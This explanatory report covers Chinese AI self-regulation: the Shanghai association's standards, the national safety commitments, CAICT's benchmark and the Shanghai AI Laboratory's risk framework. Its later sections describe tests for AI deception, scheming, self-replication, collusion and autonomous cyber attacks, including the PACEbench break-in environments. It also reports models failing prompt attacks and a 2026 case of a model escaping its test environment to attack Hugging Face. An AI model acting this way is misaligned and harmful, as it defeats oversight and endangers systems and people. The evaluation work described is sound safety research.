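# The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association and China's national AI self-regulation bodies

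## What is the Shanghai association, and what rules can it make?

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association (上海市人工智能行业协会, SAIA) is a non-profit body of AI companies and related organisations in Shanghai. It helps run the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), a trade fair and policy meeting that the city has held since 2018, and publishes voluntary technical standards. Its work falls under what Chinese officials call self-regulation (行业自律, also translated "self-discipline"), in which companies accept rules or make promises through an industry body without being legally required to. Companies must also follow compulsory rules, such as filing and registering generative AI services with the internet regulator before public release.

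Outsiders easily confuse four kinds of organisation in this field. An industry association is a membership body that speaks for the firms of one trade, and the Shanghai association does this for one city. An industry alliance is a looser consortium of companies and institutes that work on common projects. The national one is the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (中国人工智能产业发展联盟, AIIA), or "the alliance" for short. A ministry's research academy, such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, is part of the state. CAICT also runs the alliance's secretariat. Yu Xiaohui heads CAICT and is also the alliance's secretary-general, as Wang Miao (2025) reported in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*. A state laboratory does the research itself. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which builds and tests AI models, is one.

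### A city trade body and its conference

The association held its inauguration at WAIC on 11 July 2020. Shanghai's acting mayor unveiled the Laboratory the same day, the last of the conference, according to *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC* (He Wei, 2020). The association's inauguration date comes from its own profile on Fudan University's *Partners* page, which is also the source for most of what follows on its membership.

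The profile lists members but gives no total. They include large technology companies (Huawei, Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, SenseTime, iFLYTEK), start-ups in chips, robots and autonomous driving, and organisations that use AI rather than build it, such as Bank of China and a Shanghai hospital group. The association has four specialised committees, on the metaverse, finance, medicine and intelligent robots, and two working committees, on standards and talent. Three more were in preparation, for transport, smart devices and education, and none of the nine is dedicated to safety.

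An earlier Shanghai consortium used the same English initials as the association. The electronics group INESA and 21 other founders, including Tencent, SenseTime, ABB and Microsoft's research arm in Shanghai, set it up under the guidance of the city's Commission of Economy and Informatization, according to the Shanghai state-assets regulator's *上海仪电发起成立上海人工智能发展联盟*. The head of the commission attended the consortium's first chairmen's meeting in May 2019, where the founders discussed supporting WAIC, according to the commission's *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance held the first chairmen meeting* (2019). The association now uses the consortium's watchwords, "empowerment, innovation and cooperation". It may well be the consortium in a new legal form, but no public record documents a succession.

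The association's secretary-general is Zhong Junhao. According to a speaker biography, the Shanghai Intellectual Property Administration's *Speaker of Round-Table I* (2025), Zhong is also secretary-general of the Shanghai AI Standardization Technical Committee, the expert body for the city's official AI standards. No public document names the government department that formally supervises the association. The Commission of Economy and Informatization is the most likely candidate because it is the lead department for the city's AI industry and guided *AI Pioneer*, a casebook on small companies that the association compiled with two city agencies.

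The association's profile describes it as the "Secretariat" of WAIC, involved in overall planning and focused on the closing ceremony, awards, talent and international sections. The city's account features different organisations. The Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *Press Release for Media Briefing of the Shanghai Municipal Government* (2025) lists the official hosts of WAIC 2025 as nine national bodies, including the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, together with the Shanghai government. A vice-president of Donghao Lansheng, an events group, answered questions at that briefing. A Donghao Lansheng company also holds the authorisation to carry out organising work for the 2026 conference, according to an outside expert's procurement opinion, Shanghai University of Finance and Economics' *单一来源采购专家论证意见表* (2026).

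The association's claim could still be true, because a list of hosts would not normally include a secretariat. The association clearly does some of the work. Its deputy secretary-general, Xu Qi, presented the exhibition figures for WAIC 2026 at a city government press event, as Liu Songhui (2026) reported in *世界人工智能大会即将开启 上海“先导产业”加速寻找确定性*. But the hosts are government bodies, and a commercial company has the contract-level authority, so "secretariat" is best read as the association's own word for a supporting role.

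### What the 2022 regulation gives it

The association's legal basis is a regulation that Shanghai's legislature passed on 22 September 2022 and that took effect on 1 October. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has an English translation of the regulation's earlier articles, *Regulations for the Promotion of the Development of the AI Industry* (2022). The full Chinese text is the Shanghai legislature's *上海市促进人工智能产业发展条例* (2022).

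The central provision, Article 8, covers "AI industry associations and other AI-related industry organizations", so it does not give the Shanghai association a monopoly. These bodies are to protect their members' lawful interests, promote the technology, strengthen self-discipline, gather industry statistics and write standards. Protecting members comes first in the list, and the article does not specify how a body should discipline anyone. Later articles add more specific tasks, nearly always led by a government department.

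| Article | Work for industry organisations | Who leads or encourages it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | A catalogue of recommended algorithm models; guidelines for joint work on algorithms | Economy and informatization department, with others, for the catalogue; the city encourages the guidelines |
| 37 | A leading part in national, industry and local standards; group standards written ahead of them | Market regulator, economy and informatization department |
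| 42 | Standards that grade how intelligent robots are and test their safety in use | The same two departments |
| 49 | Methods for judging how well AI applications work | "Relevant" city departments |
| 50 | Guidelines for valuing AI assets such as models and datasets | Pudong New Area |

Other bodies handle the more sensitive functions. Under Article 16, developers of models that involve the public interest may voluntarily submit an assessment report to the government, rather than to an industry body. Article 64 assigns inspection and supervision to government departments. Article 66 assigns ethics to a separate expert committee. The committee organises the writing of ethics guidelines, assesses the risks of AI in areas such as health and public safety, and guides the ethics research of companies, universities and industry organisations, including the association.

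It is slightly unclear whether this text is still current. In a July 2025 release, the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality listed "revising" the regulation among the city's key actions. The list also includes establishing the ethics committee, which dates from 2022, so it mixes completed actions with planned ones. A copy of the regulation on the city government's website, printed in December 2024, carried no note of any amendment, and no amended version has been found since, so the 2022 articles are the ones to rely on.

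### How the association makes a standard

The association makes rules mainly through group standards (团体标准), which are technical standards that associations and similar bodies issue for voluntary use. Government authorities issue national, industry and local standards. Two trial versions of the association's procedure for group standards are public. One uses the code T/SAIA and gives final approval to the chair of the council, while the other uses T/SAIAS and gives it to the secretary-general. The second is presumably the working version, because the association's published standards carry its code.

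1. Any member can propose a standard, and so can any outside organisation or individual. The proposer submits a draft and a plan for funding the work, and the application form has a space for at least three supporting organisations. The association can also start a project itself.
2. The secretariat convenes member representatives and industry experts, who judge whether the standard is necessary and feasible. It then announces the project and deals with objections.
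3. A lead organisation forms a drafting group of at least two organisations, with no more than three people from each. Drafting normally takes up to 12 months, or six on a fast track.
4. The secretariat puts the draft out for public comment, generally for at least 30 days.
5. Reviewers whom the secretariat has chosen vote on the revised text. It needs three-quarters of them in favour.
6. The secretariat checks the final text, the secretary-general approves it and the association publishes it. A fresh review follows, as a rule within three years.

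Members and non-members alike may adopt the association's standards voluntarily. Anyone who wants to offer training, testing or certification based on those standards needs the association's authorisation. This control could matter commercially, but it gives the association no power over a company that ignores the standards.

Under Article 7 of the procedure, the association encourages applications to turn its group standards into national or industry standards "when conditions are mature". The procedure does not define maturity or set a timetable, and the authorities that issue those standards would make the decision. The association has a closer link to official standard-setting at city level. According to the Shanghai market regulator's table of responsibilities, *上海市人工智能标准体系建设任务保障措施分工表*, two city departments and the local AI standards committee are responsible for technical review of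 Shanghai's AI standards. Zhong is secretary-general of that committee and also approves the association's own standards under the T/SAIAS procedure.

### One standard, start to finish

The association's *智能算力云平台评估规范* (2025), numbered T/SAIAS 037—2025, sets out how to evaluate the cloud platforms on which customers train and run AI models. The association numbers its standards in order of publication, so it had probably issued close to forty by then. Another standard, *科学智能语料库建设导则* (2025), covers building collections of scientific data for AI.

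*团体标准《智能算力云平台评估规范》（征求意见稿）编制说明* (2025) describes how the cloud standard was drafted. A working group under Shanghai Intelligent Computing Technology, a computing company, formed in October 2024. The association's experts unanimously approved the project in December. After three meetings in March and April 2025, the group agreed on a sixth draft to put out for comment. The association published the standard on 12 November 2025, and it took effect the next day.

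Largely the same organisations wrote the standard, tested it and were the first to adopt it. Eighteen organisations drafted it, including Alibaba Cloud, ZTE, several chip makers and the association itself. Every comment that the drafting note records from before the public consultation came from a company in the drafting group, and the group accepted them all. The group also tested the requirements on its own members' platforms and recorded a match on every item. The three companies listed as first adopters were also drafters. This overlap is not scandalous for a technical standard, because the firms that know the subject also sell the product.

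A platform can earn one of three grades: basic, enhanced or leading. A basic platform must meet all the mandatory requirements. An appendix suggests that an enhanced platform should also meet at least 8 of the 26 optional ones, and a leading platform at least 21. Operators apply voluntarily, with a self-assessment and supporting evidence. An "assessment management body", which the standard does not name, then appoints experts or an outside firm to review the documents and, where necessary, test the platform. An operator that falls short gets a lower grade or none. The security chapter covers ordinary cybersecurity: encryption, backups, access control and protection against network attacks. The standard has no requirement on whether a model behaves dangerously.

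A later draft is closer to AI safety in that sense. In February 2026 the association was consulting on *人工智能 智能体能力分级与评测方法* (2026), a method for grading AI agents (software that carries out tasks on its own). It was the second such project, after a November 2025 draft on agent evaluation, *智能体评测指标与方法* (2025). The 2026 draft has four levels, from an agent that follows single instructions to one that sets its own goals and coordinates other agents. "Safety and alignment" is one of its five areas of ability. At level 3, for instance, an agent must recognise safety risks in complex settings, start basic protective measures itself, and notice and correct departures from the values it should follow. The draft's bibliography includes a 2024 specification for agents from the national alliance.

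The scoring is less strict than the headings suggest. Testers add up an agent's points over all test items, divide by the maximum and multiply by 100, and the agent passes if the result exceeds a baseline of at least 80. There is no separate minimum for safety. If safety items carried 15 per cent of the points, an agent that failed all of them but did everything else perfectly would score 85 and pass a baseline of 80. The draft has some protection against this. Testers must deduct points for harmful acts such as malicious deletion of data, and should set a higher baseline where safety matters more. They may, but need not, fail an agent outright for unlawful conduct.

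### The humanoid robot guidelines

The association's best-known contribution to AI governance is the Humanoid Robot Governance Guidelines (人形机器人治理导则), which it co-signed but did not lead. The guidelines came out on 6 July 2024 at WAIC's forum on the rule of law. The Shanghai Law Society, an association of legal scholars and practitioners, led the drafting, according to a short report in the trade paper China Electronics News, on the page that carries Wang Wei's *人形机器人伺服系统三大难点待突破* (2024). The other signatories were the association, the Shanghai AI Standardization Technical Committee, a research base of the Shanghai courts and the National and Local Humanoid Robot Innovation Center. Of these, only the center builds robots, and IoT World Today's *Shanghai Publishes First-Ever Humanoid Robot Governance Guidelines* leaves it out of its list.

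Most of the 30 articles, which NetEase carried in full as *《人形机器人治理导则》*, set broad aims, such as that robots should not threaten human safety or dignity and that their algorithms should be explainable. A few are concrete. Article 19 bars robots from changing their goals or methods without authorisation. Under Article 22, developers should build in risk warnings and a way to interrupt a robot remotely if its user loses control and it may break the law or ethical norms. Article 25 provides for safety assessment and certification at the design and manufacturing stage, and Article 26 provides for a regular public report on the safety of humanoid robots worldwide.

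But no article makes a particular body responsible for the report or the certification. Article 17 only encourages the creation of bodies for ethics research and compliance review. Article 30 lets any relevant organisation in the world sign, and signatories apply the guidelines voluntarily. They have no duty to report, are not audited, and face no consequence under the text for a breach, so a robot maker could sign without changing anything. The Law Society's vice-president, Shi Weidong, promised regular updates and further signatures, so the guidelines may have been meant as a first draft of something firmer.

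### Other pledges

In its Fudan profile, the association also takes credit for "rule of law, ethical, and safety initiatives and reports" but names none of them. The robot guidelines presumably count, but no other pledge from the association can be documented with a date, a text and a list of signatories. China Electronics News mentions three earlier Shanghai documents on AI, law and the responsibility of the young, but credits them to the city in general. The association was not among the founders of the West Bund Dialogue, a network on AI safety and governance that began in July 2024. The founders listed in Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *西岸对话* (2024) include the Laboratory, Huawei, and research institutes of Alibaba, Tencent and SenseTime. The association counts all four companies as members.

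The association has no pledge on record comparable to the alliance's Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments of December 2024, in which companies made promises in their own names. This matters because a company pledge differs from a technical standard.

Governments also launch their own texts at WAIC, and these are easy to credit to the wrong body. The best known is the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), which appeared in the same week as the robot guidelines. It is a diplomatic document, addressed to countries, on data protection, development and the role of the United Nations. In one sentence relevant to the association's work, the declaration mentions laws, risk-based testing and ethical review, then encourages "more timely and agile self-discipline norms for the industry", but it does not specify who should write them.

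## What did companies promise through the national alliance, and who checks?

Seventeen Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺, "the 2024 Commitments") through the national alliance on 24 December 2024, making six voluntary promises about how they would build and release AI. No outside body has reported checking whether they kept these promises. CAICT, which drafted the promises, collects the companies' own accounts of what they do and separately tests some of their models.

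### How far the alliance is an industry body

The alliance dates from 2017, and companies belong to it, but the state runs much of it. According to Singer's *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology guides it. CAICT, the ministry's academy, provides the secretariat, and Yu Xiaohui leads both. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) describes the alliance as part of CAICT, which is understandable but formally wrong.

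The 2024 Commitments use "we" for the companies and call themselves industry self-regulation. But in its 2026 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, CAICT says it researched, drafted and released them through the alliance.

The promises are self-regulation in the sense that companies can decline to sign and no law obliges signatories to keep them, but the term is misleading if it suggests that the industry wrote its own rules. Singer argues that the ministry's backing gives the promises extra weight, because Chinese industry initiatives usually follow government priorities. That is plausible, because a company that needs the ministry's goodwill has a reason to answer when CAICT asks for information. But CAICT also depends on the companies' cooperation, which makes it awkward for CAICT to judge them. Its 2026 report thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile, all signatories,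 for their help.

### The 2019 pledge and the rules that followed

In 2019 and 2020, alliance working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations on AI governance and created an earlier pledge, the Industry Self-Discipline Joint Pledge (行业自律公约). Singer argues that these recommendations were the basis for China's regulations on deepfakes and on recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see online. If so, the 2024 Commitments might also become a basis for law.

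The alliance's early work can fairly be said to have foreshadowed the recommendation rules, which took effect in March 2022, and the deepfake rules, which took effect in January 2023, but the claim that it was their foundation needs more evidence. The industry ministry co-issued both sets of rules, so CAICT's ideas could have influenced the drafting. But the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, led on both, and Singer does not match any of the alliance's recommendations to an article in either. Officials and companies may have been worrying about the same problems at the same time.

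CAICT is leading work on an industry standard for managing the risks of AI systems, with specific requirements on organisation, processes and risk control. Companies promised much the same things in the first of the 2024 Commitments, so the standard is a more direct sign that the Commitments could become more formal. It would put part of the pledge into an official document, though not necessarily a compulsory one.

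### The six promises

The table follows the English text of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). "Red-teaming" means having experts attack a model to find ways to make it misbehave.

| Commitment | What companies promise | What is left open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety teams | A named leader and specialist team; "realistic" risk baselines; risk management from development to deployment; suitable precautions for open-source releases | Each company sets its own baselines, with no stated consequence if a model crosses one |
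| 2. Model testing | Red-teaming before a release or update; tests of reasoning and of performance in fields such as health care, finance and law | No pass mark, and no duty to publish results or hold a model back |
| 3. Data | Detection of deliberately corrupted training data; encryption and access controls for business secrets and users' files | No outside audit |
| 4. Infrastructure | Monitoring of software and hardware; regular simulated attacks; a plan for handling incidents | Who should receive reports of weaknesses |
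| 5. Transparency | Disclosure of safety measures, and of a model's abilities, limits and risks | Format, level of detail and deadline |
| 6. Research | Study of bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots; publication of findings | How much research, and on which dangers |

Commitments 3 and 4 mostly cover ordinary information security, as does the security chapter of the Shanghai association's cloud standard. Commitments 1, 2 and 6 relate more closely to the dangers specific to advanced AI. Commitment 5 matters most for checking the others, because outsiders can judge only what companies disclose.

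The preamble places the companies under "the oversight of all stakeholders" but creates no complaints procedure, inspection powers or penalties. A company that broke a promise would risk its reputation and perhaps some goodwill at the ministry, but it would lose nothing under the 2024 Commitments themselves.

### Who signed

| Group | Companies |
|---|---|
| Large technology and telecoms companies | Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Volcano Engine (ByteDance's cloud business), China Mobile, China Telecom's AI company |
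| Developers of large language models | DeepSeek, Zhipu, 01.AI, **MiniMax (Shanghai)** |
| Other AI and security companies | iFlytek, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm, 360, **SenseTime (Shanghai)** |
| Joined by July 2025 | Honor, Vivo, ZTE, Sangfor, Qi An-Xin |

The first three rows list the original 17 signatories. Only MiniMax and SenseTime signed through companies registered in Shanghai, and none of the five later signatories is a Shanghai firm. DeepSeek and MiniMax are easy to miss in the English list, where they appear as "Beijing DeepQuest" and "Shanghai Xiyu".

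Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, called the 2024 Commitments the strongest collective position on safety that Chinese industry had yet taken. The signatories include most of the country's leading developers, but not Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, or StepFun, a Shanghai developer.

### What the Seoul commitments add

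Seven months earlier, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had made a similar pledge at a summit in Seoul. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) cover only "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. Singer found similar and sometimes identical language in the two documents and concluded that the Seoul commitments had probably inspired the Chinese text directly. Both include commitments to red-teaming, internal responsibility for safety, publishing models' limits and safety research.

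The two sets of commitments differ most in what happens when a model turns out to be dangerous. Seoul signatories promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose them and give examples. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The 2024 Commitments have no equivalent. The closest provision is the "risk baselines" in commitment 1, but the text does not require a company to stop when a model crosses one.

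Suppose a company's tests show that a new model would substantially help someone build a biological weapon, and the company cannot fix the problem. A company that signed in Seoul should already have decided whether this risk is intolerable and, if so, has promised not to release the model. A company that signed only the 2024 Commitments has promised to run the tests, have a process for handling risks and tell the public about them, but it could arguably do all that and still release the model.

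Seoul signatories also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to explain what role outsiders play in checking their compliance. The Chinese text has no such deadline, but it goes further on data, infrastructure and open-source releases. Open-source releases matter a great deal in China because many of its leading developers let anyone download their models. Singer suggests that Chinese officials may have seen red lines as too restrictive while they were trying to reassure the technology industry and use AI to boost the economy.

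The Seoul commitments are also voluntary, and AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that compliance was patchy and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled their commitments. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit. The UK government added more organisations to the list in February 2025, and Concordia AI then counted three Chinese firms. But critics can check whether a signatory has published a framework with thresholds. CAICT's 2026 report does not mention this framework, and its one-sentence summary of Seoul covers only testing before release.

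### What changed in the 2025 Framework

On 26 July 2025, at WAIC in Shanghai, Yu led the release of an expanded text, the China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework ("the 2025 Framework"). According to CAICT's announcement, representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Center for Information Industry Development, another state think tank, took part. The text presents the 2025 Framework as an initiative of the members of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) called the network's creation a pivotal moment for China's governance of advanced AI.

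Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) noted that the first five commitments stayed the same in substance. A new seventh commitment covers international exchanges on safety, public education and training in AI skills.

The sixth commitment changed most. Companies are now to assess how people might misuse AI "in frontier fields" and prevent misuse in high-risk settings. The 2025 Framework does not define frontier fields or high-risk settings. At the same event, Yu warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials, but the commitment does not mention any of these.

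The revision also dropped the earlier references to agents, robots and "uncontrollable elements". The last phrase was the closest the 2024 text came to addressing the danger of humans losing control of an AI system. The new version covers frontier risks at greater length but more narrowly, with less emphasis on what an AI system might do by itself and more on what people might do with it.

The seven commitments do not provide for verification. As in 2024, the preamble accepts public oversight only in general terms. In its accompanying announcement, CAICT said it would work with signatories on disclosure and on "testing and verification" (测试验证), but it gave no timetable and did not say whether an independent body would take part.

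### What companies have disclosed

CAICT had begun collecting information a few months earlier. According to Concordia AI, CAICT asked signatories to send details by 15 March 2025, including how they organised their safety teams and what datasets they used to evaluate safety. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and pointed to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which describe how those companies handle increasingly dangerous capabilities.

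In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed practices under the six original headings, and CAICT and the alliance published 43 of these practices on a website. According to CAICT, the entries cover team structures, risk management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response. Concordia AI described them as brief summaries of common practices, "relatively generic" and without detailed insight into what individual companies do. A reader could learn from such entries that companies red-team their models, but not how a particular model performed or what its developer changed as a result.

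There were 22 signatories by then, so presumably four did not take part. CAICT's report does not name the 18 participants or mention any penalty for staying out.

The paper also doesn't describe any outside check on what the companies disclosed. According to the paper, industry "could" in future use controlled trials and work with third parties to make sure that disclosures are true and that the practices work. CAICT had presented testing and verification as a next step in July 2025, but this was still a proposal in January 2026.

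### Did DeepSeek refuse to sign?

AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from the second round of commitments at WAIC 2025. A withdrawal by China's best-known AI start-up would be a bad sign for the whole scheme. The counter-argument is that the July text was a plan for follow-up work and was not open for signature, so there was no second round for DeepSeek to join.

CAICT's publications mostly support the counter-argument. Its announcement of the 2025 Framework lists the institutions that released it but does not list company signatories, and mentions "signing companies" only as partners in implementing it. CAICT's 2026 report gives the number of signatories for the 2024 Commitments but not for the 2025 Framework. DeepSeek was among the original 17 signatories of the Commitments, and Concordia AI found in July 2025 that five more companies had joined, with no sign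 that any had left.

So DeepSeek's absence is not evidence that it refused to sign anything. The 2025 Framework contains seven full promises, which makes it more than a work plan. CAICT seems to expect the existing signatories to follow them, though it has not said whether companies that signed six commitments in 2024 have accepted the revised sixth and the new seventh. DeepSeek may well have been one of the 18 companies that disclosed their practices, but this is unclear from CAICT's report.

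### What CAICT tests

CAICT's model testing is the nearest thing to an outside check. CAICT launched the AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024 and runs it with the alliance and more than 30 organisations. According to CAICT, the benchmark has more than a million test items and over 20 attack methods. It covers prohibited content, data security and social ethics. A 2025 revision added categories including safeguards, applications and frontier risks.

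The most informative results concern models that write computer code. CAICT tested 15 open-source models from three signatories: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated the risk as controllable for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarised the full results, which CAICT published in November 2025. People without expert skills got working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts. The models refused fewer than 40 per cent of advanced prompt attacks and resisted 53.7 per cent of requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes.

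These figures reflect poorly on large Chinese companies, so CAICT is evidently willing to publish bad results. But most of the results it reports are anonymous, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) pointed out. This makes it hard for customers to avoid a weak model or for the public to put pressure on its developer.

CAICT invited companies to register their models for its 2026 tests. It planned to run the tests in June and July, then issue certificates and publish the results. A company that expects to do badly can presumably stay away, though CAICT could in principle download open-source models and test them without the company registering.

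The benchmark also does not measure whether companies kept their promises. In the 2024 Commitments, companies promised to test their models, not to reach a particular score, so a high-risk rating does not prove a breach. Even if a model rated well, someone would need to see internal records or interview staff to check whether the company had red-teamed it before release or given its safety team real authority. Neither the 2024 Commitments nor the 2025 Framework gives anyone the right to do so.

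### Where the pledge stood in late 2026

The latest published count is 22 signatories, from CAICT's January 2026 report. The count was the same in July 2025, so recruitment had stalled for at least six months. *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026) still used the older figure of 17 in February. The headlines of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* from May to October 2026 mention no new signatories or second round of disclosures. This is only weak evidence that there were none, because a small update might not make a headline, though a large one probably would.

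A separate, newer self-discipline pledge covers how AI agents handle personal information. It was released at the China Internet Conference in July 2026, with 31 companies, including Tencent, Baidu and Meituan, as its first signatories (Sina, *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 31家企业共促AI生态规范*, 2026).

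## How does the Shanghai AI Laboratory's role differ from the association's?

The Shanghai AI Laboratory builds AI models, tests other developers' models for dangerous abilities and publishes the results, naming the models. There is no record of the Shanghai association doing any of this. Neither body can force a company to act. But under the Laboratory's risk framework, a developer should stop work on a model that is too dangerous. The national alliance's commitments include no such provision.

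### A laboratory that also builds models

The Laboratory opened at WAIC in July 2020, on the same day as the association. The German think tank MERICS's *Profile* classes it as a "New R&D Institute", a type of state-backed research body, and calls the resources of such laboratories excellent without giving a budget. Zhou Bowen, who has headed the Laboratory since July 2024, was previously chief scientist of IBM's Watson Group and then ran AI research at the online retailer JD.com.

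In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues describe the Laboratory as perhaps the most technically capable institution in China for evaluating advanced models. It develops the InternLM family of language models and the InternVL models, which also handle images. It runs OpenCompass, a platform that compares models from many developers on hundreds of benchmarks.

Zhou's guiding idea on safety, the "45-degree law", is that safety should improve in step with capability. At WAIC 2025 Zhou announced SafeWork, a group of projects that try to put this idea into practice. Concordia AI reported that they include a platform for training safer reasoning models, a reasoning model of the Laboratory's own, and research on formally verifying code that AI agents write.

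The Laboratory's agenda is broader than most official Chinese thinking on AI safety because it includes dangers that would remain even if every chatbot obeyed the content rules. People close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice means security and control of information, and Graylin found that leading developers generally treat it as a matter of compliance.

### The risk framework

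The Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 as a guideline for developers of general-purpose models. The Laboratory's website for it, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, lists four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, loss of human control, accidents in critical infrastructure, and wider harm to social and economic institutions. The tests cover seven areas:

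- cyber attacks
- biological and chemical dangers
- persuasion and manipulation
- deception and scheming
- AI research and development outside human control
- self-replication
- collusion between AI agents, for example to commit fraud

The framework's thresholds are red lines, which mark intolerable outcomes, and yellow lines, which are early warnings based on concrete scenarios that could lead to those outcomes. To set the lines, analysts consider where a model is deployed, where the threat comes from and which of the model's abilities would make the harm possible. For example, a model that can write attack code is more worrying if anyone can download it than if it runs only inside one company.

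| Zone | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Green | Deploy as normal and keep monitoring |
| Yellow | Strengthen safeguards and control deployment |
| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is adequately reduced |

The red zone fills the largest gap in the 2024 Commitments, which never require a company to hold back a dangerous model. But the guideline is voluntary, and its lines are outcomes and scenarios, so someone still has to judge whether a test score means that a model has crossed one.

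The framework has had some influence. It had reached version 1.5 by February 2026, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites that version. Concordia AI has since written a framework for models that anyone can download, Tse, Galeev and colleagues' *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Three contributors came from Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), a leading developer, but the Laboratory did not take part in the drafting.

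### What the tests found

The first evaluation, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covered 18 models from seven developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, OpenAI and Anthropic. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber attacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. In the tests of deception and self-replication, most stayed in the green zone, though some reasoning models reached yellow. On biological and chemical risks, the Laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, and said it would need more detailed work to reach a firmer conclusion.

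The newest version of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 models available by the end of January 2026. It updates five of the seven areas, leaving out biological and chemical risks and collusion. Its overview doesn't give a zone for any area, while the 2025 overview gave one for every area except collusion. This makes it harder to tell how close the newer models are to the lines.

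The cyber test, PACEbench, measures whether an AI agent can break into computers by itself. It has 32 simulated environments: 17 with a single vulnerable machine, seven with several machines, five chained environments in which the agent must break into one machine to reach the next, and three behind modern firewalls. The agent gets five attempts at each. The overall score runs from 0 to 1. The several-machine and chained environments each count for 30 per cent of it, and the other two types count for 20 per cent each.

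Of the ten models with published scores, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 0.335, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 0.280. Alibaba's Qwen3-max was the strongest Chinese model at 0.190. Agents often broke into single machines but struggled to find the vulnerable one in a group, and none completed the longest chain of attacks.

These numbers need some care because the text and the results table disagree. According to the text, no model got past a firewall, but the table shows one success in three for three models. If the text is right, Claude's score falls to about 0.27 and that of the Shanghai company MiniMax falls from 0.153 to about 0.085, although the top three stay in the same order. The worst performer in the text is a ByteDance model, at 0.075, but xAI's Grok-4 has 0.012 in the table. Some scores in the table are also impossible under the all-or-nothing marking that Liu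 and colleagues describe, so they presumably gave partial credit.

AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, the Laboratory's summary, reports that in persuasion tests, models shifted the other party's opinion in the intended direction in 82.2 to 98.8 per cent of cases. Larger models were not always more persuasive. Liu and colleagues describe the new tests as one AI model persuading another, so the effect on people could be much smaller.

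They also tested remedies. Training models on records of how people resist persuasion reduced the shift in opinion by up to 62 per cent. In another experiment, one agent attacked a system while a second repaired it, and after five rounds the stronger models stopped at least 90 per cent of attacks. Agents that build up their own memory and tools can pick up unsafe habits, and simply reminding them to be safe gave only superficial protection.

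The Laboratory's February cyber results are already a poor guide to what current models can do. Graylin and colleagues recount that by the summer of 2026, OpenAI's GPT 6.0 had escaped from its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Concordia AI, which runs a separate risk monitor, reported in August that several models had crossed a key threshold on it.

### Can a developer fairly test its rivals?

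The obvious objection to having the Laboratory evaluate models is that it has a stake in the results. Graylin and colleagues point out that it is a model developer, a government-supported institute, a commercial operation and a potential evaluator of competing models. It could choose tests that suit its own models, or go easy on companies that the government favours. There is no evidence that it has done either, but an outsider would find such bias hard to detect.

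The main counter-argument, which they also make, is that a laboratory learns to test models by building them. A good evaluator needs to understand how training changes a model's behaviour, and how a model can score well because the test questions were in its training data. An organisation that only sends questions to finished products will miss some of this. The Laboratory has no known public reply to the objection.

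Neither evaluation includes any of the Laboratory's own models. The Laboratory therefore avoids grading itself, but readers can't compare its models with those it criticises. It has published its methods and released a testing toolkit, DeepSafe, with more than 25 datasets, which helps others check its results. Someone else still has to repeat the tests, and the inconsistencies in the cyber results suggest that this would be worth doing.

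Access is a bigger limitation. Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that the Laboratory can legally demand to see companies' models before release, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval. Both evaluations used models that were already available. So the Laboratory might discover that a model belongs in the red zone, but probably only after its release. Withdrawing a downloadable model would then achieve little, because people would already have copies.

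### CnAISDA and the West Bund Dialogue

The Laboratory's international standing comes partly from its membership of CnAISDA, the network that presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of other countries. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists eight members:

- the Laboratory
- CAICT
- the China Center for Information Industry Development
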